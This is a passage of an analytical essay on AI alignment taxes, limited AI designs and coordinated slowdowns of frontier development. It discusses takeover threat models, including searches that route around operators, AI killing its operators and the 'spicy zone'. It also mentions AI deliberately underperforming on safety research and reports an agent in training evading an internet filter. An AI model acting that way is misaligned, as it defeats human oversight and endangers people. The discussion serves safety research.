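If the rival accepts the same restriction, the leader is again twice as capable as the rival, without any technical improvement. But the rival is now level with the outsider, and a stricter agreement would put it behind. How strict an agreement can be therefore depends on how far its weakest member is ahead of the strongest developer outside it. The members can accept stricter limits if they bring the outsider in or slow it down.

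Stopping alone would set the leader back far more. If it paused for a year while the rival carried on, the rival would reach 64-hour tasks and the leader would still be at 16. The illustration leaves out price and reliability, which also matter to customers. It also assumes that a developer restricts the systems it uses internally, but a developer might restrict only its products and use a stronger model to build the next one.

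### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for development, to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the rule in the illustration, in which a developer gives up some of its lead for safety and stops doing so when the lead runs out.

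In June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Within four months, Anthropic had both made its own commitment to pause depend on its lead and asked for a mechanism that would bind everyone.

Employees across the industry took a similar position in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter they published on 28 July. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. Willison later put the number of signatories at 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier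 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Axios reports that they said no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so an agreement needs penalties. The signatories may instead be in an assurance game, in which each company would gladly slow down if it could be sure that the others were doing so. Reliable inspection might be enough to solve that. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories wanted ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, which would help in either case. But they signed as employees, and their companies, which also have investors to satisfy, may be less willing to slow down.

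OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The company said that AI development might someday accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it down, and that it hoped to help develop the means to do so under the US government's leadership. OpenAI promised to prepare for a joint slowdown but did not commit to beginning one.

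OpenAI did stop some work on its own. Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. In August OpenAI announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and it held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. In September, an agent in training got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but was releasing models again by November.

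These decisions show that a leading developer will accept some disadvantage alone. The disadvantage may have been modest, since a two-week delay uses up about 8 per cent of task length in the illustration. The pauses also followed OpenAI's own security failures, so they protected the company as well as the public. They are much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for a danger that hadn't yet caused it any trouble.

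On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow down the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons, that AI had begun to help build its own successors and that the agents which attacked Hugging Face could have done far more damage if they had been more capable. He thought that even an extra year or two, if developers used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes this and describes his plan:

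1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic adopted the first step, which involves evaluators, by itself, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is the easiest part of the plan because a company that accepts evaluators gives up some secrecy but hardly any capability. It also prepares companies for the rest, since a company can safely hold back only if it can tell whether others are holding back too. Amodei left limits on progress, the hardest part, to joint action. He warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and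 would need government support.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis also expressed support. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities out of their public products. That would limit what customers can use but let the race inside the laboratories continue.

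The critic Dave Karpf objected that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was winning. Karpf also questioned, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The illustration partly supports his suspicion, because a restriction that applies equally to everyone preserves the leader's advantage. A slowdown may still be a good idea, but the other companies have a reason to want someone other than the leader to write the terms.

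Governments were less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. Amodei had insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. Chip restrictions correspond to the option of slowing the outsider down in the illustration. They would give the democratic companies more room to restrict themselves but would probably make China less willing to join them.

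On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. The companies acted together on how they supervise themselves, but the accord does not address how fast they build.

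In November Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. He said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. He also described one way a safety measure can make up for some of these losses. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice.

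If this happens often, the alignment tax is smaller than a comparison of the models alone would suggest. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz liked the idea but thought Anthropic's record was mixed. He wrote that the company sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that by racing to build superintelligence it encourages others to race too.

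### Which remedy fits which complaint

If a limited system can't do the task, no agreement among developers will enable it to. Even if every country committed to provability oracles, the oracles still couldn't run an experiment or draft a treaty. Only a better design can help, such as one that allows longer answers that people can check, or one that gives a myopic agent an overseer with more foresight.

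If a system can do the task but loses customers to less careful rivals, a better design may narrow the gap, while a law or an agreement can close it without changing the system. For example, if regulators required every trading firm to have a person approve each trade, firms that used tool AI would no longer be at a disadvantage, though trading would be slower.

The pivotal act doesn't belong clearly under either remedy. Rivals are the reason anyone needs it, so an agreement that restrained them all would reduce the capability the task requires as well as end the competition. One commenter on Critch's first post described this as a trade-off in which a plan with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. Yudkowsky's warning about the deadline still applies, since an agreement that collapsed after two years would leave developers with the same choice and more rivals.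 A two-year agreement would answer his version of the objection only if designers used the time to build a system that was both strong enough and safe enough by the time the agreement ended.

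## A sharp dichotomy or a gradual cost

An agreement gives more time to make systems safer, and the value of that time depends on how safety and usefulness are related. According to the safety-capability dilemma, a system below some threshold can't do anything important and a system above it is dangerous, so no system is both useful and safe. The alternative is a gradual tradeoff, in which designers give up some capability to gain some safety. This loss of capability is an alignment tax, which developers may be able to accept.

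### One curve with two outcomes

Both pictures can describe the same system. Suppose that designers can hold a system to any fraction x of its full capability, and that its risk of causing a catastrophe is

$$H(x) = 10\% \times x^{4}$$

The risk is 10 per cent at full capability but only a sixteenth of that, about 0.6 per cent, at half capability. If people will tolerate a risk of 1 per cent, x⁴ can be at most 0.1, so x can be at most about 0.56 of full capability.

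If the task needs x to be 0.5, there is a safe window from 0.5 to 0.56. The designers give up almost half of the system's capability, but the system can still do the task. If the task needs 0.7, the risk is at least 2.4 per cent and there is no safe window. The curve is the same in both cases and has no threshold. The claim that this system is either too weak or too dangerous is therefore true only for the second task.

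A real threshold can even help. If the risk rose with the twentieth power of x instead of the fourth, it would stay near zero for most of the range and then rise steeply. x could then go as high as 0.89, so the system could do both tasks safely. Safety depends on where the danger begins compared with the capability a task needs, and safety research can raise that point. On the original curve, cutting the risk at full capability from 10 per cent to 4 per cent would bring the second task within the acceptable risk as well.

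The example also treats usefulness as all or nothing. Suppose instead that the benefit is proportional to x, and that a catastrophe would do a thousand times as much harm as the full system does good. The expected net benefit is then x − 100x⁴, which is positive and at its highest when x is about 0.14. On this curve, some heavily limited system is always worth having if the task has no minimum requirement. The dilemma therefore needs a task with a minimum, like the pivotal act in Yudkowsky's version.

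Everyday work may need only limited capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that tasks very often don't need state-of-the-art intelligence, and recommends finding ways to match a system's intelligence to the difficulty and danger of each use. It also warns that some requests that are safe individually are unsafe in combination, so limiting the intelligence used for each request doesn't guarantee safety.

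### Leike's three taxes

Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, described the alignment tax as the cost of insisting on AI systems aligned with human values. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises his view that people can either find ways to pay the tax, for example by coordinating so that every developer pays it, or reduce it by finding methods that are easier to align.

Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, divided the tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

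- The performance tax is the ability that a model loses when developers align it.
- The development tax is the cost of the work, including researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who give feedback.
- The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one that is aligned well enough to release.

Leike measures the performance tax by the extra computing power that the aligned model needs to catch up. If it has to write two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it has to write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, its total work is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 times as much, which is a tax of 30 per cent. (Leike gives 40, but those tasks would have needed one answer anyway.)

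This measure shows how a tax can turn into a dilemma. Suppose an unaligned model solves a problem 80 per cent of the time, an aligned model solves it 60 per cent of the time, and somebody can recognise a correct answer. The aligned model needs only two attempts to do at least as well, since at least one will succeed 84 per cent of the time. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it needs about 1,600 attempts to reach 80 per cent. If it can never succeed, no amount of computing power will help, and the tax is infinite.

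The size of the tax developers can bear depends on how a model is used. Leike thought even a 10 per cent tax might be too high in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another model. When OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with restrictions, the less restricted Stable Diffusion and Midjourney became more widely used, though Leike pointed out that the products differed in other ways too.

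AI systems that do alignment research don't have to compete for customers. If the research needed for each new model would cost 1 per cent of the model's development budget before any tax, a tax of 1,000 per cent would raise that to only 11 per cent. Leike concluded that a tenfold or even a hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable here, as long as it didn't compound from one generation to the next. Delay would still matter, because alignment research has to keep up with progress in capabilities.

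The tax can also be negative. OpenAI made InstructGPT by using human feedback to train versions of its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. In one comparison, people preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. That comparison left out the effect of content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests. Leike guessed that the whole InstructGPT effort cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3.

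InstructGPT is a problem for models of AI development that assume a trade-off between safety and performance, because training GPT-3 on human feedback made it both better behaved and more useful. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* assumes that competing developers divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete, so spending more on one leaves less for the other. That assumption is still reasonable for spending on a security team or a long series of tests.

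### What alignment has cost so far

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that measures such as giving a model a suitable prompt helped larger models more and did not compromise their performance. This early result was encouraging, but it is now mainly of historical interest because the measures were mild and the models were far weaker than today's.

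Training on human feedback reduced capabilities more noticeably. According to Leike, the first version of InstructGPT got worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study that found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The remedy that worked best in that study was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, but a slight loss remained.

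The loss of capability looked much larger in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three such models, all built from the same 32-billion-parameter base model, to refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, each refusal follows a short, fixed passage of thought, while in SafeChain it follows a long one. They then asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions and counted the answers that another AI model judged harmful. The table gives the results for one of the models, s1.1-32B, with accuracy averaged over three tests of mathematics and science.

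| Version | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it reduced the model's accuracy to below its level before reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by about seven points. Taken alone, this table seems to show a gradual tradeoff between capability and safety.

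The other two models don't fit that pattern so well. SafeChain training lowered DeepSeek32B's accuracy on PhD-level questions by only one point and cut its harmful answers from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. LIMO32B lost eight points of accuracy, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. So the loss of accuracy depended on how well the training suited the model, and there was no fixed trade-off between accuracy and safety.

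Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable, but only for the procedure they studied, in which safety training comes after reasoning training. They used one simple recipe and included no reasoning problems in the safety training, so it isn't surprising that a model which practises thinking briefly and refusing would get worse at long problems. The harms are also far from catastrophic. One sample question asks for the "f word" in Spanish. The reasoning model worked it out, and after safety training on SafeChain the model still tried to answer but got the word wrong.

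Researchers have since looked for ways to reduce this loss of capability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several, including freezing the parameters most important for reasoning while the model learns to refuse, and using shorter chains of thought in safety training. In November, *SAVeR²* (2026) proposed training on moderately difficult examples with rewards that a program can verify. The method is meant to improve safety without any loss of general ability.

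*SAVeR²* also defines the safety tax as any drop in reasoning performance caused by safety training, so a method that causes no drop incurs no tax. The 2025 survey defined the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. That definition assumes the loss is unavoidable, which only experiments can show, and the remedies so far suggest that much of the loss came from crude training. None of these studies measures how much capability a system strong enough to cause a catastrophe would lose by being made safe.

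### A tax that changes with capability

The tax on a weak system may say little about the tax on a strong one. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, treats the safety that a technology needs as a function of how capable it is. If C is the total investment in capability and S(C) the investment in safety needed to avert the danger, the required tax is

$$\tau(C) = \frac{S(C)}{C}$$

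Some problems have a solution that people can find once and keep using with little effort, so S levels off. Error-correcting codes, for example, solve the problem of noisy signals. Other problems, such as computer security, never end because new technology keeps creating new ways to attack, so S keeps rising. Many problems are a mixture, with one hard part that people solve and a smaller part that needs continuing work.

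Cotton-Barratt expects the required safety tax to start low, because a weak technology needs few safeguards, and to rise while researchers are still working out how to make it safe. There will usually be a peak before the tax settles, as it eventually should, at the level needed to apply the finished safety measures. How hard it is to keep investing enough in safety depends most on the height of the peak, then, roughly in order of importance, on how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and what the final level is. A peak of 0.1 per cent would be easy to meet, but developers would have to coordinate very closely if safety ever needed a thousand times as much investment as capability. For AI, Cotton-Barratt thinks the peak will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

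This explains how a gradual cost can look like a threshold. Suppose that developers are willing to spend up to 20 per cent as much on safety as on capability. While the required tax is 5 or 10 per cent, their systems are safe. If the tax then jumps to 300 per cent as capability increases, every system they build beyond that point is dangerous, even though they could still solve the problem by spending more. The dilemma then becomes a claim that the capability people need lies beyond that point. Governments could move the point by making developers spend more on safety, which is the first of Christiano's two approaches.

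But money may not be enough. Cotton-Barratt notes that some safety research may be possible only once a certain level of capability exists, and that some of it takes time however many people work on it. Developers who reach the peak quickly could then have money for safety but no useful way to spend it. The model also replaces the line between safe and unsafe with contours, each showing the investment needed to keep the risk at a given level. For well-understood problems, the contours lie close together, and a little more redundancy greatly reduces the risk. For AI they may lie far apart, because people have little idea how hard the problem is.

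### The sweet spot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also thinks of safety as something that changes as capability rises. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) is about using AI to improve three things: the ability to develop AI safely, the ability to judge how risky it is, and the ability to hold back when necessary. The "sweet spot" is the range of capability in which two conditions hold:

1. AI systems are capable enough to improve these three things radically, if people can get them to do the work.
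2. The systems have no realistic way of disempowering humanity, given the precautions that people have taken against it.

The sweet spot is a safe window that doesn't require any single system to perform a pivotal act, since many systems and people can each contribute a little. People can also raise the window's upper limit, for example by using AI to fix security holes that a hostile AI would need. Carlsmith calls the range beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could take over and people depend on their choosing not to. People could still use AI for safety work there, but only if they had made enough progress in shaping its motives.

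Carlsmith doesn't claim that the sweet spot exists. The capabilities that would help most with safety may be the ones that make a takeover possible, or the dangerous capabilities may come first. This is essentially Yudkowsky's view. It may not hold equally for every kind of help. For example, AI might become useful for negotiating agreements at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires.

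The sweet spot could also be too brief to use. If capability doubles every four months, as in the earlier illustration about developers' leads, a sweet spot whose upper end is twice its lower end lasts four months. The window in the x⁴ example, from 0.5 to 0.56, would last about three weeks. Developers could stay longer only by holding back. Carlsmith suggests that if they can hold back for only a limited time, the sweet spot may be a good place to do it, because researchers would get less help from AI in an earlier pause and would be working with systems that could take over in a later one. But he doesn't consider this conclusive. Early restraint may make later restraint easier by giving people practice and time to build institutions for it, and a plan to race ahead and slow down only when danger is near invites scepticism.

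Even a long sweet spot would be wasted if people couldn't get good safety work out of the systems. They might be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, or the systems might deliberately do worse work on safety than on other subjects. People may also fail to recognise the sweet spot when they are in it. Finding its lower end would require judging how much an AI could contribute to research nobody has done yet, and finding its upper end would require knowing whether the AI could defeat all their precautions, which they can't safely test by letting it try.

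In the comments on *AI for AI safety*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth accepted a single scale of capability as a simplification, but doubted that there is a single highest level that a company can safely deploy. The level would be different for a company that made ordinary mistakes than for one that did everything right, which he thinks no company of more than about ten people has ever managed in a new field. Different companies also have different limits, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had acknowledged most of these complications in an earlier essay and left them out for simplicity. If Wentworth is right about ordinary mistakes, the sweet spot ends at a lower level of capability in practice than in theory. OpenAI's failure to run its usual monitors before the July breach is an example of such a mistake.

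### Theorems about trade-offs

Some researchers have tried to prove that safety and capability conflict. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, studied steering, in which developers add a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs, to push its answers towards a behaviour such as harmlessness. Let r be the strength of the push, and let B be a behaviour score that runs from −1, if every answer is bad, to 1, if every answer is good. Let P be the chance of a correct answer to an unrelated question, and let B₀ and P₀ be the values without steering. In the simplest case, the results are

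$$B \ge \tanh(a r + \operatorname{artanh} B_0), \qquad P \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} b^2 r^2\right)}$$

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the behaviour. Near r = 0, the first expression changes in proportion to r and the second in proportion to r². Taking a = 1 and b = 0.5, which lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues fitted to their tests, gives these values for a model that starts at −0.5 and 90 per cent:

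| Strength of steering | Behaviour score, at least | Correct answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 89% |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 40% |

On this picture, the first steps towards safety reduce capability very little and the last ones reduce it a lot. The proof alone doesn't establish that light steering has little effect on capability, because it gives only an upper limit on correct answers, and the true figure could be lower. The evidence for that comes from tests on Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. At a steering strength of 2.5, its behaviour changed from mostly bad to mostly good, or the reverse, while its answers to multiple-choice questions got only moderately worse.

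The result assumes that a flat boundary can separate the model's representations of good and bad answers, with the vector pushing towards the good side. It also assumes that the push acts like random noise for unrelated questions. The noise assumption is doubtful when the useful answer and the harmful answer require the same knowledge, as with a virus that both vaccine researchers and attackers want to understand. Steering away from harm would then push directly against the useful answers.

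Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a sharper conflict in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They show that a system cannot be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know", and it is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at a human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

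The proof adapts the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of mathematics and computation. In the proof's basic form, a system A has to determine whether computer programs always finish or may run forever.

1. Somebody writes a program G that asks A whether G always finishes. If A says yes, G runs for ever. Otherwise, G stops at once.
2. If A said yes, it would be wrong, so an accurate A never says yes.
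3. Therefore G always stops.
4. People who trust A can follow these steps and prove that G stops, but A can never say so.

Adding the answer to A doesn't help, because somebody can write a new program about the improved system. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, and to deciding whether a program ever takes any action on a list of harmful ones. They also show that if A only has to give probabilities that are always within 0.25 of the truth, there is still a program that finishes at least 99 per cent of the time and on which A always abstains.

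The theorem defines accuracy as making no errors and human-level reasoning as having no gaps, so a system that solved every problem except G would not count as human-level. Panigrahy and Sharan say that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Curing a disease or planning how to prevent a catastrophe needn't involve a program that refers to the system judging it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that an accurate, trusted system would be too weak to be useful, although it does rule out one that matches people on every problem.

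*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) claims to prove that only narrow AI can be certified permanently safe. According to the paper, people can check a general system at a single moment, but no algorithm can confirm that the result still holds each time the system changes itself. Having a second AI supervise the system wouldn't help, since any AI capable of the job would need checking too.

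Even if the proof is sound, it concerns certification by a general method. A system that nobody can certify may still be safe, and designers may be able to prove that one change is harmless even if no method works for all changes. "Narrow" here also has the unusual meaning of a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, whereas AlphaFold is narrow because it works on one subject. A system with broad abilities might therefore count as narrow if its designers prevented it from modifying itself, which is close to the second of Arbital's routes to a useful limited AI.

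## Whether the five objections are one argument

Critics say that every limited design is either too weak or too dangerous, but they give a different reason for each one.

| Design | What designers restrict | Why it should be safe | What tighter limits cost | How critics say it falls short | Proof, measurement or argument | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Its answers | Short or checkable answers leave little room for manipulation | Long answers, such as plans and designs | Mainly too weak for the task | Argument, plus a proved ceiling on the harm and good that a short answer can do | Some answers are hard to find but easy to check |
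| Tool AI | Its power to act | People can refuse a bad plan | Speed, and learning by doing | Mainly too weak against rivals | Argument, plus a proved limit on speed when people approve every action | A rule that binds every rival removes the disadvantage |
| Low-impact agent | Its side effects | Disruptive plans lose more points than they gain | Large changes, including good ones | Too weak for the task | Measurement in small simulated worlds | A useful plan may have less impact per unit of gain than a dangerous one |
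| Quantilizer | How hard it optimises | No action becomes much likelier than it was in trusted behaviour | Strategies that people almost never try | Too weak for the task | Proof for the worst case, plus three small games | Successes may be commoner than catastrophes |
| Myopic agent | How far ahead training rewards it | Training doesn't reinforce schemes that the overseer can't follow | Strategies whose point the overseer can't see | Both | Measurement in small test environments | The overseer may have enough foresight |

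Nobody has proved or measured any of these trade-offs for a system strong enough to cause a catastrophe. If the five objections share one underlying reason, evidence about one design bears on the others. The good results for low-impact agents in SafeLife would then be encouraging for oracles too.

### The shared search

The case for a single argument is that all five designs search through possible answers, plans or actions for ones that score well. In a September 2021 discussion, Ngo and Yudkowsky called this consequentialism, meaning the choice of actions for their predicted results. Yudkowsky argued that the danger comes from the strength of the search, whatever system carries it out. To avoid the idea of a scheming mind, he suggested imagining a faulty time machine that produces whatever output will in fact lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no desires, but if killing its builders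 would lead to more paperclips, it may well produce an output that kills them.

Nate Soares, who moderated the discussion, summed this up as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". He imagined a plan for a start-up that would succeed almost every time anyone followed it. The plan would need a good response to every setback, including ways to find and exploit competitors' weak points. He compared it to a laser that can refocus in fog and get past mirrors to reach a distant target. An operator who tries to switch off the AI or change its goal is another such obstacle, so people are asking for a plan that overcomes every obstacle except their own interference.

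The argument runs as follows:

1. People can't do the job now, so it needs a plan that works despite obstacles that would defeat them.
2. To find such a plan, a system has to predict how the world, including people, would respond to many options, and keep the ones that work.
3. The same process can find ways around the system's operators.
4. So a search strong enough for the job is strong enough to do great harm, and a weaker search can't do the job.

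An oracle's answers and a tool's plans come from this search, even if a person has to act on them. A low-impact agent searches just as hard and may find harmful plans that its penalty doesn't cover. A quantilizer uses a weaker search, and a myopic agent depends on its overseer's foresight, so critics expect both to fail at their tasks.

Ngo suggested a planner that considers only hypothetical situations and never carries out its plans. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be noticeably less dangerous. But users could describe the real world to it as the hypothetical situation, and it would then be planning for the real world without any internal change. Yudkowsky also described a perfectly safe planner, a one-line program that prints an instruction for Ngo to save the world. This program is both safe and useless because no work went into the plan.

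*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) considers whether training could offer a way out of the dilemma if people rewarded only harmless plans. Rohin Shah, who later helped develop MONA, described an AI that learns from people's ratings of its replies to messages. Yudkowsky answered that people can rate an AI's work reliably only while the AI is too weak to fool or harm them, and that a pivotal act would lie far outside that training. Shah agreed that there was no particular reason to expect safety there, but saw no strong reason to expect disaster either.

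Yudkowsky presented step 4 as a forecast, not a law. He thinks people who understood minds well enough could build one with almost any combination of abilities, but that developers will reach dangerous combinations first. He also asked readers not to call any of these points his main argument, since he had chosen them to answer Ngo. The shared search is therefore a reason to expect all five designs to fail, but it depends on a forecast about how developers will train AI.

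### Ngo's doubts

Ngo accepted that a strong enough search would be dangerous, but doubted that useful systems would need one that strong. Because evolution shaped people to survive and compete for power, and hardly at all to do science, he inferred that an AI as good as Einstein at science would be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but expected Ngo to overestimate the difference. In a comment on Ngo's later write-up, the AI researcher Beth Barnes objected that predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than doing science has with surviving among chimpanzees.

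In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo points to tasks that AI had already mastered. Experts once regarded chess as a pinnacle of human reasoning, but the program that mastered it was useless for almost everything else. Ngo also sees a continuous range between memorising patterns and general intelligence, because a system that memorises more and more patterns has to start understanding them. If he is right, there may be many useful systems well short of the dangerous end. Yudkowsky replied that he could accept that an AI might prove the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ended, but that designing nanomachines was a problem of a different order.

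Ngo also asked whether developers could train a planner to spend 99 per cent of its time on the task and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system able to design nanomachines would be deadly if it spent even 1 per cent of its time on how to kill its operators. If such a system did the equivalent of ten years of human thinking, 1 per cent of that would be about five weeks.

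One of Ngo's hopes has become less plausible since 2021, when he suggested that an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month. Yudkowsky pointed to Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered, had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. By 2026 developers were deliberately training models for long tasks, and some models could work alone for many hours.

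In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether consequentialism is a precise enough idea to support such a confident forecast. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had already trusted one powerful idea too much, that an AI would become far more capable by improving itself, because systems had since become impressive without doing so. Yudkowsky answered that he was still right about what self-improvement could do, but had overlooked a more boring route to progress, using far more computing power.

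Ngo then asked for a successful prediction that the theory had made in advance. Yudkowsky offered everyday ones. For example, if a regulation stops people from making money in one way, they will look for another. He said he would love to have detailed advance predictions, but that science has only two major examples of general optimisers, natural selection and human beings. Ngo found it all the more worrying that the theory had predicted nothing new about either.

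In an exchange that Shah and Yudkowsky reproduce, Ngo compared consequentialism to the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which Ngo thought was too loosely defined to make reliable predictions. Yudkowsky compared consequentialism to calculus, which nobody expects to predict the planets' motion by itself. But Yudkowsky's comparison also helps Ngo, because the shared search may explain why usefulness and danger tend to rise together, but we can't use it to work out how strong a search has to be to become dangerous, or how strong it has to be to do an important job.

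Shah makes a similar point about partial measures. If an AI only describes its plans, a catastrophic plan has to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't notice where it leads. This restriction raises the level of intelligence at which disaster becomes possible, perhaps by enough, though it doesn't solve the problem. Yudkowsky replied that the restriction is no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world when humans carry them out.

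Yudkowsky named things that would count against his view. If designing nanomachines were no different in kind from predicting protein structures, he said, people might be able to do it safely with a successor to AlphaFold 2. He also said the kind of AI he worries about would be capable enough to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, and put them on a plate. An AI that did this under its operators' control would be strong evidence against step 4, but nobody has reported an AI that can do it at all.

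### Replies that carry over and replies that don't

If the five objections were one argument, a good reply for one design should help the others. The worry about oracles is that a bad answer will pass the check, and the reply is that some answers are easy to check. That reply also works for a tool when its advice is a proof or a list of factors. It helps a myopic agent only when the check gives a result at once, because training ignores later results. It does little for a low-impact agent, which can do harm that the check doesn't cover. For example, a program could confirm that an inbox contains no spam, but it wouldn't detect that the agent had shut down the internet unless somebody had thought to test for that.

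The reply for quantilizers also applies to oracles, almost unchanged. Both designs select from a set of options only to a limited degree, so both are safe when good options are much more common than catastrophic ones. The objections to these two designs are therefore the same argument. But the reply doesn't help a tool or a low-impact agent, because a system that looks for the highest-scoring plan can choose a catastrophic one no matter how rare such plans are.

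The reply for low-impact agents sounds similar, but it is about how large an effect is instead of how often people cause it. A strict impact penalty would forbid a national vaccination campaign because it changes millions of lives, but a quantilizer could plan one because health officials often do. A low-impact agent could look for a proof of an old conjecture because the proof would change little outside mathematics, but a quantilizer probably wouldn't find one because mathematicians so rarely do. Since different jobs are hard for different designs, the designs don't all face a single trade-off between usefulness and safety, and people could often choose a design to suit the job.

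A foresighted overseer helps with tools as much as with myopic agents, because anyone who reads a tool's plan also has to foresee its consequences. Quantilizers and low-impact agents are meant to be safe even if nobody can judge each action, because quantilizers rely on a trustworthy base distribution and low-impact agents on a good measure of impact. So the objection that people can't follow superhuman plans applies to tools and myopic agents, but critics need a different argument against quantilizers and low-impact agents.

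An agreement among rivals can help with any of the five objections, because it doesn't depend on how a system works, but it would be hard to get. In his comments on Ngo's write-up, Yudkowsky compared a ban on AI to a ban on advanced metal-forging, which many countries use and profit from. Carl Shulman, another commenter, agreed that it would be much harder than banning chemical weapons. But he noted that the most advanced chips all came from one supply chain, which in 2021 relied on one company, ASML, for the necessary machines. This persuaded Yudkowsky that a ban might need only the level of cooperation countries managed in the First World War, not the Second.

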